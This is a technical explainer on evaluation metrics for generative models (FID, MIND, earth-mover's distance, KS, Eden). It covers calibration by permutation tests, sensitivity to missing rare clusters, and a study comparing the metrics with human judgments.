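Another way to reduce the number of images needed is to avoid estimating a covariance matrix. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, apply the sliced Wasserstein distance to the Inception features, using squared distances and about 1,000 random directions. They multiply the result by three times the number of features to make it similar in size to FID.

Berthet and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, claim that MIND with 5,000 images can replace FID with 50,000. They tested this on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures and a diffusion model:

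- **Real against generated images.** They checked how often two real sets scored at least as far apart as a real and a generated set. MIND separated the two cases reliably from 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.
- **Training progress.** They ranked five versions of the model, saved at different stages of training, in 512 trials at each sample size. MIND did about as well as a kernel distance and a sliced version of FID. During training, MIND with 5,000 images also followed FID with 50,000 closely.
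- **Damaged images.** They blurred real images, covered parts of them with faint squares or replaced 1 to 10 percent with celebrity faces. From 5,000 images, MIND ordered the levels of damage as well as the kernel distance did, and FID did worse on all three tasks.

This is good evidence for using MIND to follow a training run, but weaker evidence for replacing FID in published rankings, because the experiments did not compare models with different architectures and used ordinary FID without the corrections that Chen and colleagues tested. The kernel distance did about as well with equally few images, so MIND's main advantages over it are speed, lower memory use and having no kernel width to choose.

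MIND is harder to manipulate than FID, though not immune. Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of one image and altered them to match the mean and covariance of real features. The pictures still looked identical, but FID fell to 11 percent of its original value and MIND to 31 percent.

MIND and FID scores are not interchangeable. If a model shifts every feature vector by the same amount and changes nothing else, its MIND is three times its FID.

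### A worked comparison

The following procedure works for any of these scores. Suppose four real patients on the hospital ward stayed 1, 2, 4 and 6 days, and a model generates stays of 3, 5, 7 and 8 days. Pairing them in order gives differences of 2, 3, 3 and 2, so the EMD is 2.5 days. The generated stays look too long, but with only four stays in each sample, the difference could be sampling error.

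Every set in the comparison, including the baseline sets, should have the same number of stays, in this case four. A baseline from sets of 100 would be about five times lower because larger sets have less sampling error, and this would make the model look worse than it is. If the real and generated sets must differ in size, the baseline should compare sets of those two sizes.

**Comparing two sets of real data gives a baseline for sampling error.** Four other real patients stayed 2, 3, 5 and 8 days. Their EMD from the first four is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25 days, so chance alone can produce half of the model's score.

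One baseline could be unusually low or high, so it helps to repeat the comparisons with new samples. Suppose five comparisons, each with new real and generated stays, give EMDs of 2.5, 1.5, 3, 2 and 3.5, and five new real-real comparisons give 1.25, 2.25, 1.5, 2 and 1.75. The averages are 2.5 and 1.75, with 95 percent intervals of 1.5 to 3.5 and 1.3 to 2.2 (2.78 standard errors either side, the usual multiplier for five values). The 95 percent interval for the difference of 0.75 is −0.2 to 1.7, so the true difference could still be zero.

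**Run a permutation test.** Pool the original eight stays, which happen to be the numbers 1 to 8, and split them into two groups of four in every possible way. If the model were perfect, all 70 splits would be equally likely. Their EMDs are:

| EMD (days) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of splits** | 16 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Eighteen of the 70 splits give an EMD of at least 2.5, so the p-value is 18/70, or 0.26, and the test does not detect an error. With four stays on each side, only an EMD of 4 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so this result is not evidence that the model is good.

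For larger sets, a random sample of splits is enough. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well language models produce random numbers, uses 999. It subtracts the average EMD of the splits from the observed EMD, and also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the splits' EMDs so that tasks with different units can be compared. In the ward example, the average is 1.83 days and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the observed EMD is 0.67 days, or 0.9 standard deviations, above the average expected by chance.

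A permutation test is especially useful for EMD, which has no general table of thresholds. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) explains that when both samples come from the same source, the distribution of EMD depends on the data, unlike that of KS. The permutation test still keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any data distribution, as long as the samples are independent.

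### Intervals that leave something out

Many researchers calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or drawing new sets from the existing samples with replacement. Hung warns that this measures scatter but does not remove bias. Each new set repeats some samples and omits others, which adds to the sampling error already present in the original samples.

The face model in *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) has an FID of 10.87, but the 95 percent bootstrap interval runs from 11.11 to 11.36, entirely above the score. The bootstrap average is 0.34 higher than the score, and the score is probably too high by a similar amount. A reader who saw only the narrow interval might think the FID was known to within about 0.1.

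Drawing new images from one trained model also leaves out the effect of chance during training. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same ImageNet generator 25 times, changing only the random seeds, and drew ten sets of images from each version. The standard deviation of FID was 0.14 between sets from the same version and 0.44 between versions. The best and worst scores were 33.59 and 35.69.

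An interval from repeated image sets is enough to choose between two finished models, but showing that one training method is better than another takes several training runs of each. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating differences below about 1.3 percent as inconclusive, but this threshold is lenient when each method has only one run. The difference between two runs varies more than the score of a single run, and in their experiment chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.3 percent nearly half the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5 percent would require a threshold of about 3.5 percent.

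### Five tests with the same false-alarm rate

Calibrating different scores in the same way also makes it possible to compare their sensitivity. In *Refereeing the Referees*, the physicists Grossi, Letizia and Torre tested five statistics:

- sliced Wasserstein distance
- mean KS, the average over columns
- sliced KS
- Fréchet Gaussian distance, which is the FID formula applied directly to the data, with Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation
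- a kernel distance

They used single Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians with 5, 20 and 100 variables, and simulated particle jets. They compared thousands of pairs of undistorted samples to find the threshold that each statistic exceeded only 5 percent of the time. They then distorted one of the two samples in seven ways: shifting the means, stretching the spreads, weakening the correlations, raising values to a power slightly above or below 1, and adding normal or uniform noise. For each distortion, they searched for the smallest amount that raised the average score to the threshold.

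The table gives some of these amounts for mixtures with 20 variables and 50,000 samples per set. A lower amount means a more sensitive test. For correlations, the amount is the share of values shuffled within each column.

| Statistic | Shifted means | Weakened correlations | Normal noise | Time to find the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 6 minutes |
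| Mean KS | 0.005 | Not detected | 0.008 | 3 minutes |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 8 minutes |
| Fréchet Gaussian | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 47 minutes |
| Kernel | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 231 minutes |

Mean KS was about ten times as sensitive as most of the other measures to shifts and noise in the mixtures, probably because the mixtures' separate clusters make the cumulative distribution functions steep. With single Gaussians, this advantage disappeared, and all five measures detected shifts of about the same size. The Fréchet Gaussian distance was the most sensitive to changed correlations throughout.

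Results on the jets were similar, with mean KS usually the most sensitive test except to changed correlations. The Fréchet Gaussian distance depended heavily on units. It needed 22 percent of the jet values to be shuffled before it detected a difference in the original units, but only 0.6 percent after the researchers gave every column the same spread. Since most differences between the tests were modest, Grossi and colleagues recommend the one-dimensional methods for choosing between models because they need less computation. On the jets, finding the threshold took about two minutes for sliced Wasserstein and at least half an hour for the others.

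For the Gaussians and mixtures, the exact densities also allowed a likelihood-ratio test, which was typically at least ten times as sensitive as the best of the five scores. The samples therefore contained much more evidence of the errors than any of these scores used.

### Errors that carry too little weight

Calibrating a test controls how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real error. Mean KS had a correct threshold in every experiment, yet it failed to detect that shuffling the values within each column had removed all correlations between columns. More samples would not have helped, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution of any single column.

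A statistic can also respond too weakly to an error. Suppose the ward's 10,000 real records include the 40 young patients with the bone infection, and a model's 10,000 records include none. Replacing those 40 with typical patients changes the cumulative distribution function of any column by at most 0.004, far below the KS threshold of 0.019. A gap of 0.004 would be significant only with more than 230,000 records in each set. But counting the patients with the infection gives 40 in one set and none in the other. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the chance of all 40 falling in the same set would be about one in 500 billion.

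## What a missing rare region costs in each score

Leaving out the 40 patients with the bone infection changed the KS statistic by at most 0.004 because they made up 0.4 percent of the records. A similar calculation gives the effect of leaving out any rare group. It also tests an argument by Nguyen and colleagues, who expect EMD to indicate a good fit whenever the densest regions line up, "absent extreme outliers". They suspect that KS and FID have the same weakness.

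Suppose a share 1 − e of the real data comes from a common distribution A, and the remaining share e comes from a rare one, B:

real data = (1 − e)A + eB

The model reproduces A perfectly but never produces anything from B. We ignore sampling error for now by assuming that both sets of samples are unlimited.

### EMD and KS

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, place EMD and KS in the same family because each is the largest difference between the real and generated averages of a function g. Whichever g one picks, the difference is

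[(1 − e) × (average of g over A) + e × (average of g over B)] − (average of g over A)
= e × (average of g over B − average of g over A)

The factor e is the same for every g, so it also multiplies the largest difference:

EMD = e × EMD(A, B)

KS = e × KS(A, B)

The EMD result holds in any number of dimensions, as does the result for multivariate versions of KS that use a fixed family of regions, such as dKS.

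The increase in EMD therefore depends on how rare the missing group is and how far away it lies. The patients with the infection stay about 14 days longer than average, so leaving them out adds about 0.004 × 14 = 0.056 days, or 80 minutes, to the EMD for length of stay. Distance matters much less for KS, which increases by at most e because KS(A, B) can't exceed 1.

The same calculation covers a model that produces the rare group in the wrong proportion. If the group's share of the model's output is f instead of e, the factor becomes |e − f|. So a model that produces infected patients at twice the true rate gets the same EMD and KS as one that produces none, although only the first could help a team train software to recognize the infection.

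### The Fréchet formula

FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose group A has mean m, group B has mean m + δ, and both have covariance matrix C.

| | Real data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | m + eδ | m |
| **Covariance** | C + e(1 − e)δδᵀ | C |

The difference between the means contributes e²|δ|² to the score. The matrix δδᵀ, which contains the products of every pair of entries in δ, appears because mixing two groups with different means spreads the data along the line between the two means.

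If the variance within each group is σ² in every direction, the whole formula becomes

Fréchet value = e²|δ|² + (√(σ² + e(1 − e)|δ|²) − σ)²

When the rare group is not too far away, FID is roughly e²|δ|²(1 + |δ|²/4σ²). Halving the group's share then cuts FID to a quarter, while EMD and KS only fall by half. When the group is so distant that e|δ|² is much larger than σ², FID is close to e|δ|², so it is proportional to the share, as EMD is, but grows with the square of the distance.

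### A constructed example

Suppose 99 percent of the real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the other 1 percent follow N(6, 1). The model generates values only from N(0, 1).

- **EMD:** B is the same curve as A, moved by 6, so the EMD is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06.
- **KS:** The gap between the cumulative distribution functions of A and B is largest at 3, halfway between the peaks. About 99.9 percent of A lies below that point, but only 0.1 percent of B, so KS is 0.01 × 0.997, or 0.010.
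- **Fréchet value:** The means differ by 0.06, which contributes 0.0036. The real variance is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 36 = 1.356, so the standard deviations are 1.165 and 1, which contributes another 0.027. The total is 0.031.

A second model keeps both clusters in the right proportions but makes every value 0.06 too high. The table compares the two errors, first with the rare cluster at 6 and then with it at 2.

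| Error | EMD | KS | Fréchet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at 6 missing | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Everything shifted by 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.0036 |
| Cluster at 2 missing | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.0008 |
| Everything shifted by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

With the cluster at 6, EMD is the same for both errors. KS is more than twice as high for the shift as for the missing cluster, while the Fréchet value is more than eight times as high for the missing cluster as for the shift. Most users would hardly notice a shift of 6 percent of a standard deviation, but anyone who needs the rare cases would notice that they are gone. Only the Fréchet value gives the more sensible ranking in this example.

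That advantage depends on how far away the cluster is. With the cluster at 2, the Fréchet value for losing it is only 0.0008, which is now lower than the value for a shift of 0.06. EMD is also lower for the loss than for this shift, because the nearer cluster's mass has a shorter distance to move. A shift of 0.02 has the same EMD as the missing cluster, and the Fréchet value is still higher for the loss, but only by a factor of two.

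The smaller penalty is partly justified. When the rare cluster is at 2, the tail of the common group supplies about 13 times as many samples there as the rare group does, so the model still covers that region. The model misses a whole region only when the cluster is farther out.

These figures assume the model has no other faults. A model that also gets the common group wrong could have an EMD of 0.50 from A alone. By the triangle inequality, its EMD from the full data, including the cluster at 6, must be between 0.44 and 0.56. A reader who sees only a total of 0.50 can't tell whether the model has the cluster.

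The reader also can't tell whether a cluster is missing or invented, because EMD, KS and FID stay the same when the real and generated sets are swapped. A model that matches real data from N(0, 1) except for a false 1 percent of samples at 6 gets exactly the scores in the first row of the table. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes FID and similar scores for this symmetry.

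### The position of the rare cluster

Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, give an example in which the real data are 90 percent N(0, 1), 5 percent N(10, 1) and 5 percent N(−10, 1), and the model is a single bell curve in the middle. About one real sample in ten comes from the side clusters, but the model has around a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a value there. Even so, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the data and the model give to any region, is at most 0.1.

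If the model is exactly N(0, 1), the scores are:

- **EMD:** 0.92
- **KS:** 0.05
- **Fréchet value:** 5.4

KS is only half the missing share because the two missing clusters partly offset each other. At any threshold between the left and middle clusters, the model lacks the 5 percent of real data below it, but it also lacks the 5 percent at the far right. The Fréchet value is high because the missing clusters reduce the standard deviation from 3.3 to 1.

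Zhong and colleagues also warn that a model may match common modes better by neglecting rare ones. The first example shows how a score can be better for such a model. If a model has both clusters but makes every value 0.07 too high, its EMD is 0.07. A new version that corrects the shift but drops the cluster at 6 has an EMD of 0.06, so a developer who chooses by EMD will pick the version without that cluster.

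When the rare cluster lies between two common ones, the Fréchet value can be larger for a small shift of the whole distribution than for losing the cluster. Suppose 99 percent of the data is split equally between two very narrow clusters at −10 and 10, and the other 1 percent is at 0. If the model leaves out the middle cluster, the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises only from 9.95 to 10, so the Fréchet value is 0.0025, while the EMD is 0.1. A model that keeps all three clusters but shifts them by 0.1 has the same EMD but a Fréchet value of 0.01, four times as high.

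Experiments with images confirm that FID detects large losses. When Vashist and colleagues reduced the number of ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 500 and then 100, FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80 and then 35.46. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared how often different scores detected missing classes. FID had the highest rates, 93 percent when 2 of 10 classes were missing and 94 percent when 100 of 200 were.

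Those losses are far greater than 1 percent. Heusel and colleagues also started at 25 percent when they replaced celebrity photographs with ImageNet pictures. But the contamination test by Berthet and colleagues, in which FID did worse than MIND, went as low as 1 percent.

### Why KS misses errors in the tails

KS has another weakness when samples are limited. If the true share of the data at or below x is F, the share among n samples varies by chance with variance F(1 − F)/n, which is largest at the median (F = 0.5) and approaches zero at both ends. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) explain in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* that the largest chance deviation therefore tends to be near the center and can hide a smaller but statistically significant deviation in the tail.

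The example with the cluster at 6 shows how much this matters. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples, the gap between the two cumulative shares has these standard deviations:

- **At the median:** 0.0071
- **At 3, between the clusters:** 0.0011

The missing cluster produces a gap of 0.010 at 3, about nine standard deviations there. But the KS test uses the same threshold everywhere, and it has to be 0.019 to allow for the noise near the median, so the test will usually fail to detect that the cluster is missing. It will usually detect the shift of 0.06, which produces a gap of 0.024.

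For the missing cluster's gap to reach the threshold, each set needs about

n = 2 × (1.358/0.010)² ≈ 37,000 samples.

Counting values above 3.5 reveals the same error with far fewer samples. With 10,000 samples in each set, about 102 real values and 2 generated ones should exceed 3.5. If both sets came from the same distribution, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in 10²⁶. Someone who didn't know which cutoff to use could try all 20,000 samples as cutoffs, correct for the number of tests, and still have overwhelming evidence. With a cutoff chosen in advance, even 1,000 samples in each set would typically be enough, because about ten real values and probably no generated ones would exceed it.

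Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, consider the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's low sensitivity in the tails an important flaw because floods, devastating earthquakes and financial crashes lie there. Dividing each gap between the cumulative distribution functions by its standard deviation gives all the gaps the same variance, but *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) shows that this can make the test too sensitive in the tails.

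Such a correction would not help with a rare cluster in the middle, where the noise is already greatest. In the example with clusters at −10, 0 and 10, leaving out the middle one gives a KS statistic of only 0.005, which would reach the threshold only with about 148,000 samples in each set.

### Distant outliers

The exception that Nguyen and colleagues make for extreme outliers is an important one. If the cluster at 6 moves to 100 and the model still misses it, the scores are very different:

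| Error | EMD | KS | Fréchet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at 100 missing | 1 | 0.010 | 82 |
| Everything shifted by 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |

The missing cluster is still only 1 percent of the data, but losing it increases EMD as much as shifting every value by one standard deviation would. It increases the Fréchet value 82 times as much as that shift would. EMD and FID therefore do not always neglect sparse regions. Of the three scores, only KS has an upper limit that depends on the missing share alone.

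Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, state that the Wasserstein distance grows without limit as any fixed share of the probability mass, however small, moves farther away. Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2020), in a paper with the same title, note that a single outlier chosen for that purpose can raise the 2-Wasserstein distance by any amount. FID is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance between fitted Gaussians, and an extreme outlier can raise it in the same way by changing their mean and covariance.

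This sensitivity depends on how far away the missing cases are rather than how important they are, so EMD isn't a reliable test for rare cases. But reducing the influence of outliers can make the score even less sensitive to them. Nietert and colleagues propose a robust distance that can discard a chosen share of each distribution before comparing the rest. At 1 percent, it can discard the whole rare cluster from the real data in any of the examples with a single missing cluster. The remaining data match the model's distribution exactly, so the score is zero.

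For images, the feature network determines which pictures count as distant, so the same rare image can have a large effect on FID with one network and a small effect with another. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (2022) replaced real images with outliers, ten at a time, and measured the rise in FID. Trained networks such as Inception gave a larger FID for what the paper calls high-level outliers, while networks with random weights were more sensitive to what it calls low-level ones.

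### When to weight cases by their probability

An administrator planning beds from synthetic records has good reason to want common cases to count for more. Because EMD can be defined as a largest difference between averages, it limits how wrong an average cost can be. If the EMD for length of stay is 0.056 days, and one more day never changes a patient's cost by more than $1,000, then the average cost in the synthetic data is wrong by at most $56 per patient. The administrator doesn't have to specify in advance how cost depends on stay, because the limit holds for any relationship that meets this condition. A missing group that has little effect on EMD therefore can't have a large effect on average cost.

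Weighting by probability also limits the influence of noise. If a region has a probability of one in 10,000, about 37 percent of real datasets of 10,000 records will have none in it. A score that gave this region as much weight as a crowded one could be large even for two sets of real data. Every score has to balance covering all the modes against matching each one closely, and Bischoff and colleagues point out that distances may differ in how much importance they give to each.

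The case against weighting by probability is strongest when rare events do much more harm than common ones. Suppose the cluster at 6 represents years with a severe flood, which happen once in a century on average and cost an insurer $100 million. Other years cost nothing. The true average loss is $1 million a year, but a model without the cluster gives an average of almost zero. The KS statistic of 0.010 correctly limits the error to 0.010 × $100 million, or $1 million, but that is the insurer's entire expected loss.

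Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine, where a model's accuracy on rare presentations of a disease is often as important as its accuracy on common ones. They add that supplying rare cases is one of the main purposes of generative models. They therefore recommend replacing equipoint scores, which weight every data point equally, with equidensity scores, which weight every density level equally.

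The insurer could in principle keep using KS and demand a much better score. The KS statistic would have to be at most 0.001 to guarantee that the average loss is right to within 10 percent, but even a perfect model would score 0.0012 on average with a million samples in each set.

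## Experiments in one and two dimensions: good scores for poor fits

Each example so far gave a model one known error. Trained models usually make several at once, and nobody can write down their exact distributions. With only two variables, people can still see a poor fit by plotting the real and generated samples. Nguyen and colleagues used such plots to look for what they call grade inflation, in which a score makes a model look better than it is.

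### Five fits and five scores

They fitted models to pairs of columns from four public datasets and to Dart, a dataset they made themselves:

| Data | Columns | Real samples | Model | Fit, judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated buildings | Surface area, wall area | 768 | Gaussian copula | Very poor |
| Rice grains | Eccentricity, extent | 3,810 | CTGAN | Poor |
| Forest land | Direction of slope, morning shade | 5,000 | Gaussian copula | Poor |
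| US communities | Black share, white share | 1,995 | Normalizing flow | Poor |
| Dart | x, y | 1,000 | Independent component analysis | Good |

A Gaussian copula reproduces each column separately and then links the columns as a multivariate normal distribution would, so it has trouble with separate clusters. CTGAN is a GAN for tables. A normalizing flow turns random noise into data through reversible steps, and independent component analysis generates data by mixing independent sources.

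Four of the five scores already existed:

- The correlation score uses the same formula as SDMetrics' CorrelationSimilarity.
- The earth-mover's score is exp(−EMD).
- The Jaccard score is the share of all points, real and generated, that lie where the other set's density is more than a tenth of its maximum.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) score is exp(−KL), where KL is the average, over the real samples, of log(real density ÷ generated density).

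The fifth, the Eden score, is new. Its name comes from "equidensity", and it compares the two distributions as if they were contour maps of hills:

1. Estimate the density of each set by placing a small bell curve on every sample and adding up the curves. Statisticians call the result a kernel density estimate.
2. Draw contours on each estimate, dividing it into five rings from the foot of the hill to the peak. If there are several peaks, a ring can consist of separate pieces.
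3. For each ring, divide the area where the real and generated rings overlap by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Average the five results.

In an example with three rings, a good fit had overlaps of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.78, so its Eden score was 0.79. In a poor fit, the peaks did not overlap, the middle rings hardly did, and the outer rings had an overlap of 0.09, so the Eden score was 0.03.

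The main results were:

| Fit | Correlation | Earth-mover's | Jaccard | KL | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (very poor) | 0.994 | 0.124 | 0.870 | 0.658 | 0.162 |
| Rice (poor) | 0.903 | 0.982 | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.202 |
| Forest (poor) | 0.912 | 0.379 | 0.824 | 0.685 | 0.243 |
| Communities (poor) | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.261 |
| Dart (good) | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.853 |

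The correlation and Jaccard scores were both higher for the very poor fit than for the good one. Correlation failed even more badly when Nguyen and colleagues gave an untrained model the means and standard deviations of a set of points in the shape of a dinosaur. The model produced a formless cloud, but its correlation score was 0.97 because x and y have little correlation in both the dinosaur and the cloud.

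The earth-mover's score was low for the buildings and forest data, which have several clusters. However, it was higher for the poor fits to rice and communities than for the good fit to Dart. Nguyen and colleagues note that all the high scores occurred where the real data had sharp boundaries. Changing k in exp(−k·EMD) would not change the order of the scores.

The good fit's Eden score was more than three times that of any poor fit. The good fit also had the best KL score, but by a smaller margin. Nguyen and colleagues criticize KL because the very poor fit scored about as well as the poor ones. The model for the buildings had spread a single cluster across the two main clusters in the real data, so only a few real samples fell where the model's density was very low.

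### Different units for different datasets

The comparison between datasets is weak evidence against EMD, because EMD depends on units. Nguyen and colleagues say they normalized the data for the number of samples, but don't mention putting the columns on a common scale. In the emd_samples function of a similar Python package on PyPI, "normalized" also means that the histograms show fractions of the dataset.

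The scores suggest that the columns had different scales. The rice score of 0.982 corresponds to an EMD of 0.018. If both columns had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would make the means of the real and generated samples differ by about 0.02. EMD can't be smaller than this difference, so a visibly poor fit at that scale would be very unlikely to have an EMD as low as 0.018.

Both rice columns have a small range. Eccentricity lies between 0 and 1, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Rice (Cammeo and Osmancik)* (2019) defines extent as the grain's area divided by the area of the box around it. The repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) scales all its numerical columns from 0 to 1 and moves any value more than three standard deviations from the mean to the end of the scale. This removes distant outliers and creates a sharp boundary.

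A useless model can get a fairly good earth-mover's score on such a scale. The standard deviations of the two community columns are 0.25 and 0.24. A model that always produced the average community would have an EMD of at most √(0.25² + 0.24²) = 0.35, and a score of at least 0.70.

Changing the units of one dataset has the same effect as changing k for that dataset alone. If the community columns ran from 0 to 100 instead, the EMD would rise from 0.042 to 4.2 and the score would fall from 0.959 to 0.015, although the fit would be the same. The table therefore shows that a high earth-mover's score does not guarantee a good fit, but not that EMD would rank the worse of two models of the same data above the better one.

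Eden avoids this problem because changing a column's unit changes all the areas by the same factor. But Eden depends on how well the contours represent the data. Nguyen and colleagues used the Python plotting library seaborn. According to its documentation, the default smoothing works best for smooth distributions with one peak and can mislead when many values are repeated.

The building data are an example of this. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012) describes 768 records made from 12 basic building shapes, an average of 64 records per shape. A plot of surface area against wall area therefore has at most a dozen or so distinct points, which the density estimate smooths into peaks. The Gaussian copula's fit is clearly poor, but the exact Eden score depends partly on how much the software smoothed those points.

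### Variation between samples

Nguyen and colleagues also drew 5,000 new sets of samples from each of two trained models and scored them all. The middle 90 percent of the scores fell in these ranges:

| Score | Buildings (very poor fit) | Dart (good fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.96–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Earth-mover's | 0.23–0.72 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Jaccard | 0.90–0.93 | 0.83–0.85 |
| KL | 0.67–0.72 | 0.72–0.94 |
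| Eden | 0.15–0.19 | 0.69–0.88 |

The earth-mover's score for the buildings varied greatly between sets from the same trained model. Depending on the set, this very poor fit could look terrible or mediocre. The 0.124 in the main results is outside the range, and the Jaccard and KL scores for the same fit are outside theirs, so either that sample was unusual or the calculations differed.

Eden separated the two models clearly, but its scores for the good fit also varied a lot, and one set scored only 0.433. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scoring repeated samples and reporting the spread.

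Drawing extra generated samples doesn't solve the problem, as an experiment with a dataset of stripes showed. With as many generated samples as real ones, the density estimate blurred the generated stripes away, and the Eden score was 0.452. With many more generated samples, the stripes became visible, and the Eden score fell to 0.160 and the KL score from 0.996 to 0.862.

Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a sign that Eden and KL are more sensitive than the other scores. But the model had not changed, and the stripes are a real feature of the data. Eden fell because the larger sample represented the model's output more accurately, while the sample of real data remained coarse. The earth-mover's score improved from 0.941 to 0.992 as the EMD fell from 0.061 to 0.008, so most of the original distance was probably sampling error. Comparing sets of equal size is therefore especially important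 for Eden.

### Twenty people compare the contours

To test the scores against human judgment, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 20 people with backgrounds in science, data science or engineering. Each person looked at 13 pairs of plots and chose the plot in each pair whose real and generated contours matched better. Each pair appeared three times, with changes in rotation, color or position, making 39 choices. The raters did not see any scores.

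Sixteen of the 20 raters agreed most with Eden, three with KL and one with Jaccard. None agreed most with the earth-mover's or correlation score. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

| Score | Median kappa | 10th to 90th percentile of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Eden | 0.722 | 0.429 to 0.852 |
| KL | 0.606 | 0.360 to 0.727 |
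| Earth-mover's | 0.311 | 0.129 to 0.634 |
| Jaccard | 0.055 | −0.067 to 0.222 |
| Correlation | −0.019 | −0.126 to 0.221 |

If the score and a rater would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.722 means the score matched about 34 of the rater's 39 choices, and a kappa of 0.311 means it matched about 26.

This is better evidence than the five fits because each pair apparently showed two models of the same columns, so differences in units would not affect the comparison. It suggests that Eden matches people's judgments of contour plots much better than EMD does. Its advantage over KL is less certain. The difference in kappa had a p-value of 0.07, although 80 percent of raters sided with Eden on the pairs where the two scores disagreed.

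The design favored Eden in two ways. Raters saw contours rather than individual points, and Eden compares those same contours. The instructions also told raters to consider all the contours, and Eden gives them equal weight. Raters might have chosen differently if asked which model would be more useful for planning hospital beds.

Nguyen and colleagues also selected only pairs in which Eden disagreed with at least one other score. This made the differences between scores look larger than they would in ordinary use, though it did not guarantee that people would side with Eden. Suppose the scores disagree on 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, and all of them agree with people on the other 87. A score that agrees with people on 11 of the 13 would agree with them on 98 pairs overall, while one that agrees on only 5 would still reach 92.

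The p-values are also little evidence of how Eden would do on new data, because they mainly reflect how consistently different people judged the same 13 pairs. Adding raters would make the result more precise for those pairs, but testing whether it holds more widely would require new datasets and models.

Two published peer reviews raise related concerns. In *Review of: "Grade Inflation in Generative Models"*, Fazekas (2025) objects that calling a score too high assumes there is a perfect score to compare it with. He also doubts that the raters represent people in general, and asks why a model should match the geometry of the data if its users don't need it to. In a review with the same title, Rahman (2025) calls for more human ratings and suggests testing data with more variables by reducing the number of variables, then checking performance on a practical task.

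Fazekas's objection about a perfect score applies mainly to claims about whether a single score is too high. It matters less when a model that is clearly worse for the intended purpose gets the better score, because we can choose between two models without a perfect scale, as long as we state the purpose.

### Is equal weighting the cause?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these results to weighting. EMD, Jaccard and KL are equipoint scores, so crowded regions dominate the total. Eden is an equidensity score, intended to count a distribution's peaks, slopes and foothills equally. They hypothesize that all equipoint scores suffer from grade inflation and that any reasonable equidensity score avoids it.

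A two-dimensional version of the earlier rare-cluster example can test this. Suppose 99 percent of the real data form a round Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1 percent form a cluster of the same shape 6 units away. One model leaves out the rare cluster. Another keeps both clusters but shifts every sample by 0.06. For Eden, assume five rings that each contain 19 percent of the probability, leaving out the lowest-density 5 percent. With exact densities, the scores are approximately:

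| Error | Earth-mover's | KL | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cluster missing | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Everything shifted by 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

Eden gives the better score to the model without the rare cluster because that cluster lies outside all of the contours. Its peak density is only about 1 percent of the main cluster's, while the outermost contour is at about 4 percent of the main cluster's peak. Nguyen and colleagues state that their contours ignore the lowest-density 5 percent of the probability, which is seaborn's default. A tighter rare cluster could be dense enough to appear inside the contours, but it would cover little area, so losing it would still hardly affect an average of overlapping areas.

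KL, which is an equipoint score, penalizes the missing cluster far more than the shift. The cluster contains only 1 percent of the points being averaged, but the log density ratio there is about 13 because the model makes such samples extremely unlikely. A score that weights data points equally can therefore still account for rare cases if it penalizes the error at each of them heavily enough.

This advantage of KL depends on knowing the densities accurately in sparse regions, where estimates are least reliable. It also depends on averaging over the real samples. Averaging over the generated samples instead lowers KL for the missing cluster from 0.12 to 0.01, because the model produces almost nothing there.

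The choice of contours also affects what "equidensity" means. Seaborn defines a contour by the share of probability that lies below it. If the contours are evenly spaced on that scale, every ring contains the same share of the data, and giving rings equal weight no longer favors rare samples as a group. Eden still differs from EMD because it compares areas without measuring how far apart the mismatched parts are.

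Eden can therefore help detect errors in shape, such as a single broad hill where the data have two peaks, but it does not replace a direct check for rare cases. Nguyen and colleagues advise against using Eden for data with very few possible values, such as pairs of yes-or-no columns, and say that correlation may still be useful when the data should follow a simple line.

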